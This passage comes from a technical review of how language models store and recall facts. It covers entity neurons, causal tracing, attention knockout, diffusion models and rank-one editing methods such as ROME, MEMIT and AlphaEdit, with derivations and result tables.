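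Some cases on the published list also fit poorly with the claim that each cell represents an entity's identity. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a cell, which may be reasonable. But Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the city of Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in both pairs end in the same word, so these cells appear to respond to the last word of the name. The Troy cell passed the suppression test for the city and failed it for Helen, as expected if it represents the city.

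Some of the test entities are films whose titles are ordinary words, and the cells for "Cars", "Up", "Lost" and "Seven" all passed. A prompt such as "The owner of Cars" doesn't make clear that "Cars" is a film. The same search might find a stable cell for any common word, so a comparison with words that name no entity would have been useful.

The study therefore answers some of the objections that Niu and colleagues raised against knowledge neurons. Cells that respond to aliases and other scripts can't be recording only the surface form of a name, and injection changed the output much more than the grammar neurons did, though the interventions were also much stronger. Two other objections remain open. Niu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned a new capital for Canada should also recognise the country from that capital, and that a fact should survive when its terms are replaced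 with synonyms. The 2026 study varied the entity's name but asked only for facts about a given entity, so it did not test whether a cell helps the model get from a fact back to the name.

### Lesser-known entities and other models

All 200 entities are popular, and the result can't extend to every entity the model can identify. Each MLP layer in Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 neurons, so layers 0 to 5 have roughly 114,000, and these also serve other functions. English Wikipedia alone has millions of articles, so the model must identify most entities by combinations of neurons, which a search that ranks neurons one at a time would miss. Popular names may have their own neurons because they occur so often in the training data.

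The causal results were also much weaker in other model families.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Entities that then passed injection | Same cell across forms of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | not reported as a rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

The injection column allows up to five neurons per entity. OLMo-7B did best outside the Qwen family, but suppressing one entity's cell in its network also affected the control entity. In Qwen3-8B, 42 entities passed the filters for both tests. Comparing Obama with Trump gave noisy results there, so the researchers illustrated the effect with London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

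In the four models outside the Qwen family, candidate cells were spread more widely and tended to lie deeper. The stability score therefore doesn't by itself restrict candidates to the first layers, but the early concentration is partly a property of Qwen models. An engineer working on Llama could not assume that layer 2 contains a usable cell for Obama. The researchers suggest that training data or architecture might explain the difference between models, but they tested neither.

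### An access point or a store

Suppose that activating Obama's cell makes the model answer "Michelle" when asked about his wife and "Hawaii" when asked where he was born. The cell might be a store, with a write vector that contains both facts in directions that later layers can read separately. Or it might be an access point, with a write vector that contains only a label meaning Obama, which later MLP layers use to look up the facts. In either case, suppressing the cell should remove the answers and activating it should bring them back, because both experiments leave every later layer in place.

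The researchers favour the second reading and describe the neurons as giving access to factual circuits spread across the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, provide some independent support. Using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into more interpretable directions, they found directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity. These directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer. They also disrupted later attention heads that normally move an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. Recall can therefore fail at the recognition step, as it may have in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with country names.

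But in at least one case, early layers supply a fact about an entity as well as identifying it. A team at Google DeepMind studied how a model recalls the sport of athletes with two-token names. They reduced the process to five MLP layers, 2 to 6, which take a combination of the first name and surname and produce the sport. The example is narrow, with few possible answers, and it involves five layers working together instead of a single neuron.

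The entity-cell researchers also tried to change one fact, the name of Obama's wife, by adding a vector to the hidden state at his name in the cell's layer. They trained the vector to produce the new name on four prompts and preserve the original answers on six others, including his birthplace and party. They demonstrated only this one edit and evaluated it on the same prompts they used for training. The vector could itself encode the new name, and a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored at that point.

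A more informative test would activate Obama's cell while disabling the MLP layers above it. If the model still gave the same answers, the write vector would have to contain the facts or pass them on through attention. If the model lost the answers but could still identify Obama, the facts would more likely come from the later layers. The difference matters for correcting a single fact, because changing a cell that identifies Obama could affect every answer about him.

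## Tracing a fact from the subject to the answer

Suppressing a neuron for Barack Obama can remove the facts about him, but it doesn't show where the model supplies them between his name and the answer. Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing to study that path by finding the hidden states that can restore an answer after the subject's embeddings have been corrupted.

### Three runs of one prompt

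The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher gives the model this prompt and records every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The model now has only a damaged version of the name and will probably give a wrong answer. In the third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean hidden state at a single position and layer, then lets the model continue from there.

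Two differences in the probability of the correct answer $o$ summarise the outcome:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

$P$ is the probability in the clean run, $P_*$ is the probability in the corrupted run, and the remaining term is the probability after restoring the state $h_i^{(l)}$. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, the total effect is 0.35. If restoring one state raises the probability to 0.20, the indirect effect of that state is 0.15, or 43% of the total.

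Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 of 48 recovered an average of 8.7 points, or 47% of the total. The shares for different states don't add up to 100%, because a clean state at layer 15 passes much of the same information on to layer 16, and restoring either one can have a large effect. Meng and colleagues also found large effects near the output, at the last token of the prompt, which they considered unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

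They then restored the outputs of only the MLP layers or only the attention layers. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention layers. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect.

### Freezing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out which layers were responsible for these scores. They recorded the MLP layers' outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run, then kept those outputs fixed while restoring a clean state. The clean state could then affect the answer only through paths that bypassed the frozen MLP layers.

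With the MLP layers frozen, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers depended little on the MLP layers above them. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. A clean state near the bottom of the model apparently identifies the Space Needle, but it can't lead to "Seattle" unless later MLP layers process it. This counts against the idea that the state already contains the whole fact after the first layer or two.

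The experiment doesn't show what the MLP layers add. They might supply the city, or they might finish assembling the name into a form that later layers can use. Since GPT-2 also takes several layers to assemble a word, assembling the name and supplying the city could happen in some of the same layers.

### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues hypothesise that a factual association is located in the MLP modules of the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Each of these modules would take in an encoding of the subject and output memorised properties of it. The outputs would accumulate over several middle layers, and attention in high layers would copy the sum to the prompt's last token.

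They add that no layer within the middle range has a special role. Earlier work had found that reordering transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little, and from this they conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. So they do not claim that GPT-2 XL stores the location of the Space Needle only in layer 15. Recall that accumulates over several layers also fits poorly with storage in a single layer.

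### From the subject to the last token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* traced the rest of the information's path to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, it used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

The paper describes recall as three steps. In the first, which it calls subject enrichment, lower MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's state.

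Attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen positions, provides evidence for the order of these steps. The experiments blocked attention in 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, because information that has already moved in an earlier layer can get past a block. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The method shows in which layers the last token needs information from elsewhere, whereas causal tracing shows which states are sufficient to restore an answer.

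### Subject enrichment

To measure enrichment, the researchers read the subject's state with the logit lens and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They also collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words and word fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear among these words. This rate rose with depth to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words must come from the layers.

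The researchers then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at the last subject token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP layers reduced this rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. They conclude that both early and middle MLP layers store factual associations, which goes further than Meng and colleagues' hypothesis.

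This is strong evidence that enrichment depends on early MLP layers, but weaker evidence that those layers store facts. At layer 40, the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" and "Indonesia", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The state had clearly moved towards the right topic, but it did not represent only true statements about him. At the point of extraction, the model's eventual answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's state.

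A knockout that begins in the early layers also removes the MLP layers that assemble names from fragments. If GPT-2 XL no longer recognises "Iron Man", then "Marvel" and "Stark" should disappear from layer 40 whether early or later layers stored their link to the name. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on capitals has the same ambiguity.

The paper warns that reading a state through the vocabulary is only approximate, especially in early layers. Part of the rise in the attributes rate could therefore come from the approximation improving with depth. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate also increased in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The knockout experiment is less affected by this problem because it changed the early layers but measured the result at layer 40.

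### Extraction by attention

For the third step, the researchers looked at what each layer added at the last token of the prompt. They counted an extraction whenever the top token of a layer's contribution matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention layers made at least one extraction for 68.2% of prompts and MLP layers for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention layers' rate to 30.2%. That rate also fell by up to half when the researchers gave later attention layers an early-layer version of the subject's state, so attention seems to need the enriched version.

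Attention weights may store some of the links between subjects and answers. An attention head's value and output matrices together determine which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights ranked the correct answer among the ten strongest matches for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. The test applies the weights to plain token embeddings, so it only approximates what the head does with an enriched state. Still, the results make it unlikely that GPT-2 XL stores such associations only in early MLP layers.

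### Seventeen models compared

Most of this evidence comes from two GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Choe and colleagues tested each model on 100 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. They say the earlier GPT findings point to "early" MLP layers, while Meng and colleagues wrote "middle", but this is partly a difference in labels.

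Restoring clean outputs had the largest effects in the early MLP layers of GPT and Llama models. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models based on it, restoring early attention layers also had large effects, most clearly in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions. But a severing test similar to that of Meng and colleagues gave a different result. This test kept selected layers at their corrupted outputs and measured how far the indirect effect fell. The table shows the results for the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated.

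| Model | Layers | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter most in all four models, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore ran a third experiment, setting five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token, in a knockout like the one in *Dissecting Recall*. They also counted near-synonyms as matches, using a separate model to compare meanings. Blocking early MLP layers did the most damage in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the small Qwen and DeepSeek models, blocking early attention also did a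 lot of damage.

Another explanation is that attention and MLP layers have different roles. A clean attention output at the subject's position can convey the subject's identity despite the noise, so restoring it would help even if the MLP layers then supplied the fact. This would explain both the high restoration scores in Qwen and the damage from severing its MLP layers. It is also consistent with the location of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which are neurons in early MLP layers.

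Choe and colleagues tested whether attention mattered only because it joined the fragments of long names. The difference between the families remained with 100 prompts about single-token subjects. That explanation is therefore unlikely, but attention could still be passing on the identity of a single token.

Results also varied within model families. Knockout pointed to early MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B and to early attention in Llama 3.2 3B, even though restoration had shown no clear contribution from attention in the 3B model. Attention had a substantial effect in GPT-2 Large but not in GPT-2 Small or Medium. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were based on, though results for the 7B Qwen-based version were inconsistent.

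None of the design features that Choe and colleagues compared explains the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have MLP layers of similar width and use the same type of attention, yet restoration points to different modules in the two models. The number of attention heads and the size of the vocabulary don't explain the pattern either. Choe and colleagues suggest that training may play a part, so calling these "differences between architectures" may be misleading.

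They also recommend that people editing Qwen models target attention layers more than MLP layers. They did not test this by making any edits, and their severing results are a reason for caution.

### Associative memory in attention and MLP layers

It would be less surprising for attention to hold facts if its weights could work as a memory. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that they can, at least in a very small transformer. Their starting point is a matrix that stores an association $f$ between inputs and outputs:

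$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Each input $x$ has a random embedding $e_x$ of length 1, and each output $y$ has a vector $u_y$. Multiplying the matrix by the embedding of one input, $e_z$, gives

$$W e_z = u_{f(z)} + \sum_{x \neq z} (e_x^{\top} e_z)\, u_{f(x)}$$

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is interference from everything else in the memory. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each interfering term is small and the correct answer still has the highest score. With $d$-dimensional vectors, the matrix has $d^2$ parameters and can store $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an answer. If the embeddings were exactly perpendicular, the matrix could store associations for only $d$ inputs.

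Nichani and colleagues study a task in which a one-layer transformer must give the answer for a subject and a relation placed among irrelevant tokens. They describe two solutions. The first uses only attention. For the token "France", the value and output matrices produce a mixture of every answer associated with France, such as Paris and the president's name. For "capital", they produce a mixture of all the capitals. Paris is in both mixtures, so it gets the highest total. This solution requires different relations to have separate sets of answers. In the second solution, attention adds the embeddings of "France" and "capital", and the MLP layer maps the sum to Paris.

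Either solution can reach 100% accuracy if the number of parameters in the module that stores the facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Training experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations showed a similar trade-off. A model with a smaller MLP layer could still learn nearly all the answers if it had more attention parameters. Attention always needed enough capacity to find the relevant tokens.

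The proof makes it plausible that some models rely more on attention than others, since training could arrive at either solution. It concerns a model with one layer, so it can't show whether facts are stored in early or late layers. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models store facts this way.

### Diffusion language models

All the tracing experiments above used models that process text from left to right. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each token can attend to those before and after it. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the state at "Merkel" can therefore contain information from "mother tongue", which the causal mask prevents in GPT.

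Guo and colleagues corrupted each prompt by replacing the subject with mask tokens. The models were trained on masked text, so this input is closer to their training data than noisy embeddings would be. The researchers also divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so a score of 1 means the restored states recovered the answer completely and 0 means they contributed nothing.

They first restored ten neighbouring layers at a time in LLaDA-8B, which has 32. The effect was almost entirely at the subject's tokens and peaked twice, at layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. The two peaks may not mean that the model retrieves the fact twice. When they restored one layer at a time, only attention in layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23, and no MLP layer exceeded about 0.03. The early layers had to work together, as the following combinations show.

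| Restored at the subject's tokens | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLP in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLP in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |

Guo and colleagues call the second peak an artefact of window stacking, which adds up many small, redundant contributions. But the individual MLP layers in the early peak have equally weak effects, so weak single-layer effects can't distinguish the two peaks. Restoring each group's MLP outputs alone separates them better. The early group recovered 0.917 of the effect and the late group 0.207.

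They also restored one peak while holding the other to its corrupted states. Corrupting the early states made no difference when the late ones were restored. Recovery stayed at 1.012, which was almost inevitable because a clean late state already includes what the early layers contributed. The opposite case is more informative, because restoring the early states recovered 0.946 alone but only 0.019 when the late states stayed corrupted. Almost nothing that mattered had left the subject's position by layer 18, so the late layers were carrying the retrieved information onward. Separate tracing at the masked answer placed the transfer from the subject at around layers 25 to 28.

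According to these results, most of the recall in LLaDA-8B happens in the first third of the model, spread over a group of layers. Causal tracing with windows would have suggested a second site, and tracing one MLP layer at a time would have made almost every MLP layer look unimportant. Either method could mislead an engineer choosing a layer to edit.

### The relation in the subject's state

Guo and colleagues tested what attention in layer 0 contributes by letting the subject's tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time. Attending only to the words of the relation preserved 84% of the layer's effect, compared with 21% for other parts of the subject and 3% when each token attended only to itself. So the state at "Merkel" contains some information about the question before the first large group of MLP layers processes it. Guo and colleagues call this combination of entity and relation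 the factual access state.

Dream-7B showed a similar pattern, with strong early attention at the subject and a long period in which the subject's position carried most of the effect. When the researchers hid the subject from LLaDA-8B and left the object visible, the object's position played the same role. GPT can't use the object's position this way in an ordinary prompt that asks for the object, because the object isn't there yet.

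They also tested this idea by using these states to search a collection of 5,528 short texts, which had one text for each of four relations per entity. Some queries asked about two entities at once, such as the director of one film and the composer of another. Searching with a separate vector from each entity's position found both texts for 22% to 42% of these queries, depending on the model and the layout of the query. Methods that compressed the whole query into one vector never exceeded 3.1%. When the researchers subtracted what the relation's tokens had contributed through the first attention layer, they could still identify the entity in every case, but could choose among its four texts no better than chance. This is good evidence that the early state contains the question, but it doesn't show that the state already contains the answer.

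### Edits as a test of the mechanism

If the model looks up a fact using a combination of subject, wording and direction, an edit made for one sentence should often fail on a reworded or reversed question. Guo and colleagues tested this with ROME, the single-layer editing method, at layer 7 of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Their own version of ROME hides different parts of the original statement, collects the internal state each time, and fits one new value to work for all the partly hidden statements. For reversed questions, it adds a second association that starts from the new object.

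On CounterFact, the wider set of versions raised success on paraphrases from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA-8B and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream-7B. A second benchmark, BAKE, includes questions in the opposite direction.

| Edit | Reverse questions, LLaDA-8B | Reverse questions, Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, one version each | 42.0% | 73.0% |
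| Both directions, many versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

A forward edit did not change performance on reverse questions, even though these models can read in both directions. Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly a question activates an edit, on a scale where 1 is the response to the state the edit was written for. In LLaDA-8B, a forward edit scored 0.08 on reverse questions, and adding the reverse association raised this to 0.56. Questions about other subjects scored 0.03. These results fit the proposed mechanism well.

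The results for paraphrases fit less well. On a paraphrase, a single forward version activated the edit at 0.61 and the full set at 0.62, yet the full set more than doubled the effect on the answer. Most of the improvement must have come from a better new value, as they acknowledge in their own analysis, and hardly any from reaching a wider range of states. The number of versions doesn't explain the improvement either, because the method kept nearly all its advantage when both approaches used 14 versions.

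The edits were also less successful when the models answered in their own words rather than by multiple choice. On paraphrased questions that the models had previously answered wrongly in this format, only 25.5% of LLaDA-8B's new answers and 39.3% of Dream-7B's were at least partly correct.

Guo and colleagues chose to edit the early block based on their tracing results. In concurrent work, Haewon Park and Yohan Jo also found that edits to masked diffusion models worked best in early to middle MLP layers. Guo and colleagues compared different versions and directions of an edit within the early block. These comparisons support the claim that the subject's state depends on the question, but not that layer 7 stored the original fact.

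## Changing facts by editing early and middle layers

Guo and colleagues built their edits on ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed to test their hypothesis. If a middle MLP layer links the Space Needle to Seattle, rewriting that layer's weights should be enough to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits work, and several newer methods build on the same idea. But they also work at layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where the fact is stored than it first appears.

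### Deriving the ROME update

ROME changes only the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer learned in training, and the columns of $V$ the matching values. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ already fits these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, which implies

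$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

An edit should send a new key $k_*$ to a new value $v_*$ exactly, and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The standard method for such problems, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, gives $\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore

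$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ comes from the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. The original keys are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $C$ by a constant would not change the edit, because the constant cancels out.

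For the key, they take the activations at the last subject token and average them over 50 short random texts placed before the name. For the value, they use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The procedure needs only a name, a layer and a new answer, and doesn't involve finding "Seattle" in the weights.

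### A two-dimensional example

Suppose $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, the key is $(1, 0)$ and the new value is $(0, 2)$. The layer currently returns $(1, 0)$ for this key, so the required change is $(-1, 2)$, and the denominator is 1. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

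It sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, as intended. Now take a similar key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, which might belong to another tower. Its value was $(0.8, 0.6)$ and is now $(0, 2.2)$, a change of $(-0.8, 1.6)$. This is 80% of the change at the edited key, although nobody asked for it. The perpendicular key $(0, 1)$ keeps its old value. In general, a key $k$ receives the share

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

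The matrix $C$ can reduce this leakage. If the two coordinates usually rise together in the stored keys, so that the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are 0.5, the share for $(0.8, 0.6)$ falls from 80% to 50%. But $(0, 1)$, which received nothing before, now receives −50%. The update disturbs the output less along the directions that the old keys use most, and more along other directions.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

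MEMIT, a successor to ROME by Meng and co-authors, edits many facts at once and shares the change among neighbouring layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give its update for one layer as

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the target values and the layer's current outputs for those keys. A factor in $C$ sets the weight given to the old associations. ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new values against preserving the old ones. In the example above, the MEMIT update would move the output for $(1, 0)$ only halfway to its target, to $(0.5, 1)$.

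MEMIT first finds the vector to add to the hidden state at the last subject token after the top layer of the range. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. With $n$ layers left to edit, the edit to the current layer is meant to close $1/n$ of the remaining gap between the hidden state and its target. For a range from layer 4 to layer 9, the edit to layer 4 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 5 a fifth of what remains, and the edit to layer 9 all the rest. If every edit worked exactly as intended, each layer would supply a sixth of the total change. Editing a layer also changes the inputs to the layers above it, so MEMIT recalculates the keys and the gap after each step.

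These methods edit layers in or near the first third of the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that in GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 of 28 by default, and the two methods together cover layers 4 to 9. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool for trying out edits. The tool's default for ROME in GPT-2 XL is layer 17 of 48, just beyond the first third, and the paper's demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B edits layer 5 of 32.

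### Success, paraphrase and specificity

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several alternatives on CounterFact. Plain fine-tuning trains one layer on the new statement, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how much each weight can change. Another alternative is the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues. Each score is the percentage of prompts for which the model gives the desired object a higher probability than its rival. For specificity, the desired object is the original one.

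| Model and edit | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Only ROME does well in all three columns. The standard is lenient, though, since the new object only needs a higher probability than the old one and need not be the model's top answer. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers also compared text generated after 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's text over constrained fine-tuning's as more consistent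 with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best to other wordings at the 18th of 48 layers, close to where causal tracing had found its strongest effects. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the associations. But both results are averages over many facts, so they can match even if the two methods agree little on individual facts.

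### AlphaEdit and the effect of shared wording

AlphaEdit, from 2025, tries to prevent leakage by restricting the update to directions that a sample of preserved keys does not use. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor wants to leave the value for $(0.8, 0.6)$ unchanged and still map $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$. Only one matrix does both, and it changes the value for $(0, 1)$ by −133% of the intended change, whereas ROME left that value alone. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid such conflicts, but AlphaEdit does not guarantee that the values for keys outside the sample will stay the same.

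Rizwan and colleagues tested whether AlphaEdit's side effects depend on wording. For each CounterFact edit, they wrote two sets of prompts about facts that the edit should not change. In one set, they put other entities into the edited sentence, so the prompts shared most of its words. In the other, they asked about those same entities in quite different words. They then compared the model's predictions before and after the edit.

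| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability moved among leading candidates | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| An edited answer in the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer in the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Shared wording made the damage worse on every measure, as we would expect from the example if similar sentences produce similar keys. Rizwan and colleagues measured only the outputs, so the link to keys is an inference. It is plausible because the edited matrix processes every token, including words the two sentences share, such as "is located in".

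Even without shared wording, the top answer changed for nearly half the unrelated prompts. Shared wording raised that rate by only 7.3 points. The edited answers rarely appeared among the leading candidates, so most of the damage looks like a general disturbance of the model's predictions, with very little of it due to the new fact spreading to other subjects. Testing only whether the new answer appears on unrelated prompts would therefore miss most of the damage.

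### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing can identify which layer to edit to change a particular fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The strongest effects were spread widely across the model's 28 layers, and for many facts they were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

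They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so an increase from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. Edits at layer 6 scored 0.99 on average. The correlation between the strength of a fact's trace at layer 6 and its score there was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if edits worked best where tracing locates the fact.

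A regression compared how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is easy to over-interpret. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably lies between that layer and all the others. Edits at layer 28 score lower because ROME makes its change at the subject's last token, and no later attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. At the other layers, scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little left to explain. Hase and colleagues partly address this concern with further tests, which gave similar results for paraphrase and specificity scores, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localisation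 method that sets states to zero.

They also considered whether causal tracing was a poor match for the editing task, because tracing measures what restores a true answer, while ROME inserts a false one. They therefore defined four variants of the editing problem and illustrated them with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Variant | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
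| Error injection (the standard task) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the name |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the name | Make "Spain" more likely |

Tracing did not help most with erasure, although an editor who wants to remove a fact would be expected to benefit from knowing where it is. Across the four new variants and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. The relationship was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Even there, Hase and colleagues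 found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer.

Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Within those limits, their evidence removes the main practical reason for tracing each fact before editing it. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers and the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

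### Why a successful edit does not show storage

An edit can change a model's answer even if it is made in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 15 to 20 of GPT-J supply "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle", and ROME edits layer 6 to add a vector for "Paris". That vector is still in the sum when the later layers add their support for "Seattle". ROME found the vector by running the whole model, including those layers, so it is already strong enough to outweigh them. Layers 15 to 20 may still hold the old association.

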